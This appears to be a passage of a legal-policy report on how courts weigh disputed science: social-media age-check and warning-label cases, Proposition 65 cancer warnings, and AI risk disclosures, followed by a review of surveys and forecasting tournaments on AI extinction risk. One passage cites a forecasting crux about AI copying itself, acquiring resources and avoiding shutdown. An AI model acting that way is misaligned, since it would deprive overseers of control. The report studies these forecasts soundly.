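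Mississippi's law requires age checks for everyone and a parent's consent for minors. A trial judge blocked it as applied to several NetChoice members, but the Fifth Circuit suspended his order without explanation. In *NetChoice v. Fitch* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to intervene, so Mississippi could enforce the law. Justice Kavanaugh agreed because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it, but he wrote that enforcing the law "would likely violate" its members' First Amendment rights. He did not discuss the mental health evidence.

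In October 2026, a day after Florida's win, Georgia also won without a ruling on the research. The Eleventh Circuit held that NetChoice had not even fully listed which of its members the law covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

| Case | Test | State's evidence or expert | How judges treated the dispute | Latest position by December 2026 |
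|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Griffin* (Arkansas) | Intermediate in 2023, strict in 2025 | Expert on age checks | Accepted that social media harms minors, but faulted the law's fit | Law blocked; state's appeal pending in August 2026 |
| *Yost* (Ohio) | Strict, for two of three appeal judges | The advisory and other studies; no experts, by agreement | One judge found correlation sufficient, one did not reach the merits, one faulted the law's fit | State won in June 2026, but still could not enforce the law in August |
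| *Uthmeier* (Florida) | Intermediate | Relied on children's heavy use and addictive features | Accepted an important interest in preventing addiction | Injunction overturned in October 2026; case back in trial court |
| *Bonta* (California, SB 976) | Strict for "like" counts | Not decisive for the feed rules | Turned on whether algorithms are expressive | Feed rules left in place in September 2025 |
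| *Fitch* (Mississippi) | Strict in the trial court | Not discussed by Kavanaugh | Supreme Court gave no view on the research | Supreme Court left the law enforceable in August 2025 |

None of these rulings followed a full trial. Most came at a preliminary stage, where a judge only estimates who is likely to win, and the final judgments in Arkansas and Ohio were summary judgments. The courts therefore made these rulings without hearing opposing psychologists cross-examined.

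### What Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton changed

States that want a more lenient test cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify that users were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. An industry group argued that this burdened adults, who have a right to see the material. In 2004, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law with a similar aim.

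This time six justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law. Justice Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, because they have no First Amendment right to it, and that this power includes the power to ask for proof of age. In his view, adults have no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is incidental to a lawful restriction. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to show it had chosen the least restrictive method. Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech on the basis of its content.

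Thomas's argument is difficult to extend to social media. Most of what teenagers read and post there is lawful for them, so a state cannot say they have no right to it. Kavanaugh joined the *Paxton* majority and, seven weeks later, still thought Mississippi's law was probably unconstitutional. Judges in Louisiana and Virginia have since applied strict scrutiny to social media laws and ruled for NetChoice. Ohio argued in its appeal that intermediate scrutiny should apply if the court thought its law regulated speech directly (Ohio Attorney General, 2025). Clay and Ritz both refused to apply that standard, because the law's coverage depended partly on subject matter and the law exempted established news outlets.

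According to AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*, Florida is the state most likely to have benefited from *Paxton*, and the judges who first considered its appeal disagreed about how far the decision reached. But the Florida trial judge had already chosen the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, because the law's definition was content-neutral. That ruling came on June 3, 2025, more than three weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Paxton*.

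*Paxton* also provides little guidance on how much proof of harm a state needs. Everyone in the case agreed that Texas had a strong interest in keeping pornography from children, so the justices had no divided science to assess. The decision makes it easier for a state to defend an age check as a method, and it may make judges more comfortable with such checks in general. The rulings on social media do not show that *Paxton* has lowered the amount of evidence a state needs. Clay, the judge who accepted the most disputed evidence, did so under strict scrutiny.

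### What judges mean by "correlational"

Marbley, Clay and Batchelder all described Ohio's evidence as largely correlational. Marbley ruled against the state, Clay ruled for it, and Batchelder decided the case on another ground. Their description is mostly accurate, although it leaves out the trial and the Facebook study. Whether correlational evidence is enough is a legal judgment, which depends on whether the judge requires the state to prove causation or asks only whether its concern is plausible.

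The level of scrutiny explains part of this difference. Florida and Utah both cited harm to children's mental health, and Florida, whose law was content-neutral, did better in court. But Marbley and Clay both applied strict scrutiny to the same exhibits and reached opposite results. In Florida, the trial judge and the appeals court also reached opposite results on the same exhibits, both under intermediate scrutiny. In Arkansas, Brooks applied a different level of scrutiny the second time, and the state lost both times.

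Some of the remaining cases were decided on how well the law fit the harm. Brooks and Ritz both accepted that social media hurts some children, so more research showing this would not have changed their decisions. They wanted to know why the law would help and why it covered so much else. A state with an AI law could face the same problem, because a judge convinced that advanced models are dangerous could still ask how publishing a safety plan makes them less dangerous.

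## Compelled warnings when scientists disagree

In the cases on video games and social media, states cited disputed research to justify a restriction. A state that requires a warning label goes further by making a company repeat one side of the dispute to its customers. Courts have often treated the disagreement as a reason to apply a stricter test, even when every sentence on the label was true.

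### The Zauderer rule

The lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. It held that a government may compel the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

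Courts usually apply the *Central Hudson* test to a required commercial disclosure that falls outside *Zauderer*. The government must then show that the disclosure directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Nobody disputed that Zauderer's clients could owe costs, so the Court had little reason to explain what "uncontroversial" means. The word could refer to the topic or to the accuracy of the statement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California rule that made pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Court called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

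Lawyers also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies only to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. NetChoice (2025) argued in a Colorado case that it does. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also applied it to public-health disclosures, over objections from some of its judges.

### Glyphosate: five versions of one warning

The closest precedent for a disputed warning about AI is Judge Consuelo Callahan's opinion in *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023). The National Association of Wheat Growers, Monsanto and other businesses brought the suit, which concerned Proposition 65, a law California voters passed in 1986. The law requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer". Violations cost up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue. The state must list any chemical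 that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, identifies as a human or animal carcinogen.

In March 2015 an IARC panel of 17 scientists classed glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The panel found sufficient evidence of cancer in laboratory animals but only limited evidence in people. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans, as did regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. California's health-hazard agency had twice reached a similar conclusion about glyphosate in drinking water, but the law still required it to list the chemical.

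The two sides were partly answering different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Risk is the chance that it will do so at the levels people encounter. No regulator had found that glyphosate posed such a risk. But the EPA also rejected the hazard finding and criticised IARC's choice of studies.

After the businesses sued, California repeatedly rewrote the warning.

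| Version | Main wording | Why judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | "Known" has a legal meaning that shoppers would not guess |
| First alternative (2018) | California law lists it "as causing cancer" | Essentially the same message |
| Second alternative (2018) | IARC found a cancer hazard; the EPA "tentatively concluded" otherwise | Implied that the evidence was balanced or favoured IARC |
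| Third alternative | "Known to cause cancer" under Proposition 65 because of IARC; the EPA disagrees | Still told shoppers that California knows glyphosate causes cancer |
| State regulation (2022) | IARC found it probably carcinogenic; the EPA and others did not; exposure affects "your potential risk" | Still implied that glyphosate is unsafe, and no agency had found a "risk" |

Callahan, writing for herself and one colleague, held that none of the five warnings qualified for *Zauderer*. She wrote that "uncontroversial" need not mean unanimous, but that IARC was essentially alone in its conclusion. The companies also objected to repeating a message "fundamentally at odds" with their businesses. She accepted that every sentence of the 2022 warning might be true, but judged it by its overall message, which she thought still "elevates one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate".

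All five versions then failed the *Central Hudson* test. Callahan did not think warning people about a risk no regulator had confirmed would directly advance public health. She added that California could publish its opinion on its own website or pay for an advertising campaign.

She also cited *Brown*, the video game case, for the idea that a state may not regulate commercial speech based on disputed evidence. This reads *Brown* too broadly, because the case applied strict scrutiny to a restriction on fully protected speech and did not set a rule for product warnings.

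In dissent, Judge Mary Schroeder objected that the majority had rejected the 2022 warning because of the scientific disagreement it disclosed. She said the warning contained five accurate sentences, and she would at least have sent the new text back to the trial judge. She added that every product warning conflicts with the manufacturer's wish to sell more, so a company's objection shows little. She also trusted the EPA's view less than the majority did. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had set aside part of the EPA's decision on glyphosate because substantial evidence did not support it. The EPA had since stood by its conclusion and promised a better explanation.

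Schroeder is right about the individual sentences, but the majority has a point about their combined effect. A shopper who reads a paragraph headed "WARNING" is unlikely to conclude that most regulators consider the product safe.

Her other concern, which is harder to answer, is that manufacturers have a reason to pay for a scientific dispute if one is enough to defeat a warning. She cited the history of tobacco companies doing so. Callahan conceded that this concern might have some validity, but she was not convinced that anyone had manufactured the glyphosate controversy. That is a fair conclusion given how many governments had reviewed glyphosate, but it does not help a judge distinguish a genuine dispute from a paid-for one in the next case.

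### A phone notice that survived

Berkeley, California, defended a notice about mobile phones more successfully. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a wireless trade group challenged a rule requiring shops to tell buyers that the federal government limits exposure to radio waves from phones, that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra while it is connected to a network may exceed those limits, and that the manual explains safe use. The Federal Communications Commission already required manufacturers to disclose much the same information. The Ninth Circuit found each sentence of the notice accurate and applied *Zauderer*.

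Berkeley's notice described an existing federal rule and did not mention cancer, although people have argued for years about whether phone radiation causes it. San Francisco had tried a factsheet on phones that repeated a contested scientific finding, the World Health Organization's classification of radio-frequency energy as a possible carcinogen. In 2012 the same appeals court called that "misleading and controversial".

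Judge Michelle Friedland, who dissented in part in the Berkeley case, thought the accurate sentences added up to a false message that carrying a phone is unsafe. She warned that too many warnings about minor risks make people ignore all of them. Callahan's focus on the overall message in *NAWG* is close to Friedland's approach, so Berkeley's notice might have more trouble today. (In 2020 a trial judge blocked it on another ground, that federal phone regulation overrode it.)

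### Acrylamide: a more even split

Glyphosate was an easy case in one respect, because nearly every regulator disagreed with IARC. Scientific bodies are more evenly divided on acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry, roast or bake foods such as potatoes and coffee. IARC, the EPA and the U.S. National Toxicology Program all class it as a probable or likely human carcinogen, mainly because it causes tumours in rats and mice. The National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society have reported that studies in people show little or no consistent link between acrylamide in food and cancer.

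In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against Proposition 65 warnings for acrylamide in food. The court called the scientific dispute a "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources". It also thought the word "known" in the warning was misleading, and the Food and Drug Administration had acknowledged that the warning might mislead, according to Courthouse News.

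California responded by letting businesses quote an agency's finding instead, for example that IARC "has found that acrylamide is probably carcinogenic to humans". In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that version too and permanently blocked the warning requirement for acrylamide in food. He judged the warning by its "core message" and thought shoppers would conclude that the food increased their own risk of cancer.

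In that case, Loren Lipworth, an epidemiologist for the Chamber, reviewed 62 studies of people and found none showing that acrylamide in food raises the risk of cancer. Gina Solomon, a doctor testifying for the state, replied that such studies are poor at detecting the effect because cancer can take decades to develop and people's diets change. Kurt Straif, who used to run IARC's classification programme, went further and said there was no debate that acrylamide in food is "probably carcinogenic to humans".

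The judge in the acrylamide case acknowledged that California's evidence was stronger than it had been at the preliminary stage, but he ruled against the state without a trial. In *Turner II*, the government won without a trial even though experts disagreed. Neither court had to decide which experts were right, but in the acrylamide case their disagreement was enough to make the warning controversial.

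The judge also wrote that California could not "have it both ways" by defending the label's text as a neutral quotation from a scientific agency and then arguing that the label was important because it warned people about cancer.

California has since settled a similar dispute over DEA, an ingredient in cosmetics. The judgment of June 23, 2026 permanently bars the attorney general from bringing new Proposition 65 suits over DEA in cosmetics, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026).

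### Social media warning labels

Several states have passed laws requiring mental health warnings on social media, and NetChoice has sued to stop them.

Colorado's law gave platforms the most freedom. A platform with more than 100,000 active users in the state had to give users under 18 information to help them understand how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The platform could write the text itself, as long as peer-reviewed articles or a state collection of research supported what it said. It could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it at least every 30 minutes.

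Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. He considered the disclosures non-commercial, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in children's health but thought the state probably had less restrictive ways to pursue that interest. He found the platforms' freedom to choose their own words "of no constitutional moment" because the law still required them to speak.

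Colorado appealed and filed its opening brief on May 11, 2026, according to NetChoice. In *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States*, Purser and Middleton asked the appeals court to reverse the injunction. With so many states in support, such labels could become common if Colorado wins.

Minnesota was the first state to pass a law requiring mental health warnings on social media, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). NetChoice sued on April 29, 2026, arguing that the state could warn residents itself (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit*, 2026). The law was due to take effect on July 1, but MPR News (2026) found no labels on the sites it checked that morning, and the attorney general was not yet enforcing the law. A week later, Minnesota asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the label is commercial speech.

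NetChoice challenged California's label law, AB 56, in October 2026, arguing that the state was forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. On November 13 it also sued New York over a label law there, as Foster (2026) announced in *NetChoice Sues New York*.

California's label attributes to the Surgeon General the warning that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young users. This wording is more careful than "known to cause cancer", because hardly anyone claims that scientists have proved social media safe, and even Haidt's critics accept that some studies find an association. But courts blocked the glyphosate and acrylamide labels even though those warnings were also attributed to expert bodies, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the trial court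 in California. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, called such labels "subjective government warnings" and thought they were probably unconstitutional.

### Two sample disclosures about AI

A state could require an AI developer to publish either of the following texts, both invented for comparison. The first gives the state's message.

> WARNING: This service uses a frontier AI model. Leading scientists have warned that such models could cause a catastrophe.

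The second gives the developer's own assessment.

> Before release, we tested whether this model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the thresholds in our safety framework, we judged that it did not provide significant help. An outside evaluator reviewed the tests.

The first text is much easier to challenge on the ground that experts disagree. It is literally true, but so was the 2022 glyphosate warning. A developer could have a few reputable scientists testify that the danger is imaginary, and under the acrylamide decisions it would not have to show that they were right. Adding "other scientists disagree" would probably not help, since California tried that with glyphosate and lost. The text also blurs hazard and risk, because a customer could read a warning about what such models might someday do as a statement about the chatbot on the screen. The state could also easily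 publish the same warning itself.

Expert disagreement is a much smaller problem for the second text. It reports what the company did and concluded, so a scientist who dismisses the whole danger would not contradict it. A developer who agrees with that scientist can report that it found no serious risk and explain why. The state also can't publish this information on its own website, because only the developer has it. That weakens the argument that the state could inform the public itself, which counted against California in the glyphosate case.

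SB 53 requires something like the second text, but such a duty can still be unconstitutional for other reasons. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), for example, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on child-safety reports, partly because it made businesses give opinions. The law required each business to address eight factors and make a timed plan to reduce any risks it found, and it allowed the attorney general to request the reports. Martínez relied on the same decision in the Colorado case.

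A state defending SB 53 could argue that those laws mainly concerned the effects of speech on children, while a test for weapons assistance measures what a product can do. It could add that Colorado let platforms choose their words but expected them to explain the effects of social media, whereas SB 53 lets the developer reach its own conclusion. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot gives weapons assistance as text. The second is stronger, but it does not answer Martínez's objection to making a company speak at all.

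The second text also contains the judgment that the help was not "significant", so a court might decide that the text is not "purely factual". If the court declined to apply *Zauderer* for that reason, the state would have to justify the duty under a stricter test, and the disagreement among AI experts would become relevant as evidence about whether the danger is real.

Expert disagreement could help a developer defend an assessment it has already published. If the attorney general sued the developer under SB 53 for understating a danger, the developer could cite qualified experts who shared its view as evidence that its statement was reasonable.

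## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments

In the glyphosate and acrylamide cases, judges could count the regulators on each side. Regulators have made no comparable rulings on AI catastrophe, so a state that wants to show how many specialists share its concern will probably turn to surveys and forecasting tournaments. Surveys ask large numbers of researchers for their opinions, while tournaments ask smaller groups to forecast specific events and usually reward accuracy. Many surveys and tournaments ask participants to estimate the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, an estimate often called p(doom).

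### The 2023 survey of published researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran in October 2023, so its results show what researchers thought in the first year after ChatGPT appeared.

The team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. It found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents could earn $50.

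All respondents answered a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day. The term means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Nearly all of them then answered one of three more direct questions, which the team assigned at random. The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit to the general version.

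| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Sixty-eight percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If a developer called an optimistic AI researcher as a witness, the researcher might still agree with the state that caution is needed.

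The developer could also find support in the 55 percent of respondents who thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

### A median of 5 percent and a mean of 16

On the general extinction question, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

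Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 70 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16 percent. The two highest answers make up three-quarters of that total, and without them the mean would fall to 5 percent.

The real answers had a similar shape. The middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 percent, though they were probably echoing human writing, including published surveys.)

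The median better describes the view of a typical researcher. But an official who had to act on a single probability, and did not know which respondents were right, would have some reason to prefer the mean, because it accounts for the chance that the most worried respondents are right. A developer could fairly object that the mean lets a small minority determine the figure. Either side would mislead a judge by quoting only the figure it preferred.

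### The researchers who did not reply

Fifteen percent of the researchers the team contacted replied, and about six in every 15 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Because the views of the other 85 percent are unknown, the share of all the researchers contacted who would give that answer could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if no nonrespondents would, to about 91 percent, if all of them would.

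Neither extreme is plausible. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, the share across both groups would be about 22 percent. Regardless of how non-respondents would have answered, about 1,000 published AI researchers gave it at least that chance.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the survey's methods, offers a good reply to the obvious worry that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. The median on the extinction questions was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a large number of activist respondents cannot explain that result.

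The opposite problem, that sceptics stayed away, is harder to rule out. After Grace (2024) summarised the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* online, a reader objected that many researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. But some researchers knew the survey from earlier years. When Grace's team asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

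The team also used public data to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to reply. Neither group's answers differed much from everyone else's, which is mildly reassuring. But comparing careers cannot show whether the industry researchers who did not reply think like those who did.

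A careful opponent would also notice an apparent error. In one table, 71 percent of the respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. The median for that group should therefore be above 10 percent, but another table gives a median of 5 percent for what seems to be the same group. The error does not affect the headline results, but it could come up in cross-examination.

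### How the wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues deliberately asked similar questions in different ways, and sometimes got very different answers. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance of machines being able to do every task in 2047, but did not reach a 50 percent chance of their being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

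Even the format of the question affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the year when a given probability would be reached, and the other half estimated the probability for a given year. On the question about tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

The extinction answers were steadier, with medians of 5 or 10 percent. The one median of 10 percent was for extinction through loss of control of AI, which should not be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small change in the answers can make the median jump. Here it doubled although the share giving at least 10 percent rose only from 47 to 51 percent between the two versions, a difference that could be chance.

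The means varied more. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9 percent when they divided 100 percent among five outcomes, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2 percent when they considered it alone. If anything, the first number should have been higher, because that question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving.

In a different study, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

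AI Impacts doubts that the "1 in X" format would change AI researchers' answers so much, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a sensible point about the median, but the 2023 survey did not test the format on AI researchers, so the size of the effect on their answers is unknown.

The 5 percent figure covers both extinction and "disempowerment", which Grace's team included to cover outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, though AI Impacts suspects that the share may be low. A legislative finding that "AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction" would therefore misstate their answers.

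### Skill at building AI and skill at forecasting it

Machine-learning researchers may not be good at predicting the future, even though they know how today's systems work and have watched earlier predictions fail. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. The respondents' predicted dates also varied so widely that most of them must be wrong.

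Some of the respondents' forecasts already look much too slow. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous of those problems. The survey's milestone required a solution without further human help, so whether each recent proof meets it may depend on how the proof was produced, but the respondents plainly overestimated how long AI would take to make such progress in mathematics. They also gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and coding agents can already do that kind of work.

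Earlier groups of researchers erred in the other direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that the team first asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This suggests that respondents were reacting to the news, since ChatGPT came out in between.

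Averaging forecasts can make a crowd more accurate than its members if their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. It does not help when everyone makes the same mistake, which seems to have happened with the forecasts about mathematics. There is no similar way to check the extinction estimates.

Grace defends the survey on more modest grounds. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and the answers disprove that. She also argues that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on a guess about the future, and that well-informed people's guesses are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Both arguments seem right, but they justify investigating the risk more than any particular estimate of it.

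Newer data are patchy. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it said they would come soon. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

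### Who counts as an expert

Forecasts of AI risk can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The average estimate of the chance of an "existential catastrophe" was 6 percent among members of a Greek AI association, 8 percent among the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 18 percent among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI. It was 24 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things a person can.

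The average for all four groups was 18 percent. But participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, and the most-cited authors gave only 29. If those proportions had been reversed, the "expert" average would have been much lower.

A self-selected audience gave an even more extreme result. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience an adapted version of Grace's general extinction question. The median answer among 89 people was around 50 percent before the talk and around 70 percent after it. Their version included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates too. This audience was not a sample of experts, but people at a conference of AI safety researchers,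 despite their better credentials, are also self-selected.

A legislature can reduce this problem by relying on surveys with a published rule for whom to invite. Grace's team invited researchers who had published at the six venues, a list anyone can check. This rule has its own bias, because it includes a graduate student with one paper on image recognition but leaves out specialists in biosecurity or power grids, who may know more about how a disaster would unfold.

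### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether skilled forecasters would judge the risk differently. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, generalists whom the organisers chose for their accuracy on past short-range questions. Grace and colleagues give each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

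| Group | Median | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' intervals overlap slightly because there were few AI experts, but every group of specialists gave estimates well above the generalists'.

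The tournament was supposed to narrow such gaps, but few participants changed their minds. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams over several months, and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

Each group has a plausible explanation for the other's mistake. Superforecasters can say that extinction specialists usually chose the subject because it worries them, and that predictions of doom have a poor record. The specialists can reply that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, often by assuming that little would change. That assumption works well for elections but badly for a technology without precedent. Nobody has a record of accuracy on questions that take 78 years to resolve, so the superforecasters' credentials are weaker evidence for their forecasts than they seem.

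The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive experiment, published in 2024. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to look for cruxes, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other, and the concerned group ended with a median forecast of 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

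One of the best cruxes the experts found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between their forecasts by only about one point. This should worry anyone who wants legislatures to wait until the experts agree, because by the experts' own estimates, little that happens this decade is likely to bring them much closer to agreement.

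The two sides were much closer on a wider question. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was about how soon serious harm might come.

Both groups underestimated AI progress in the tournament's short-range forecasts, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This counts against treating the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk as the neutral one. But it does not show that the specialists' higher estimate is right, because the two groups were about equally accurate across the near-term questions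 as a whole, and participants who forecast well were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the institute has run a panel that answers new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public expect from AI and why. Repeated surveys have an advantage over a single one because researchers can compare each forecast with what happens next.

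AI has often advanced faster than experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's set of problems, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The test changes its problems regularly, so later scores could be lower.

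Something similar happened in spring 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

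The panel has also disagreed widely about mathematics. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the more confident forecasters were right, 14 years before the deadline.

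Superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In spring 2026, their median year for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was 2047, against 2050 for the experts, assuming it arrives this century. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by more than the experts had. These forecasts predate AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they may already be out of date. They also concern AI's capabilities, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster. In the same survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive.

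A survey answer can easily be misreported before it reaches a legislature, as happened in the panel's first report. Panellists were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and makes new cures for cancer. The average answer was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen by 2030.

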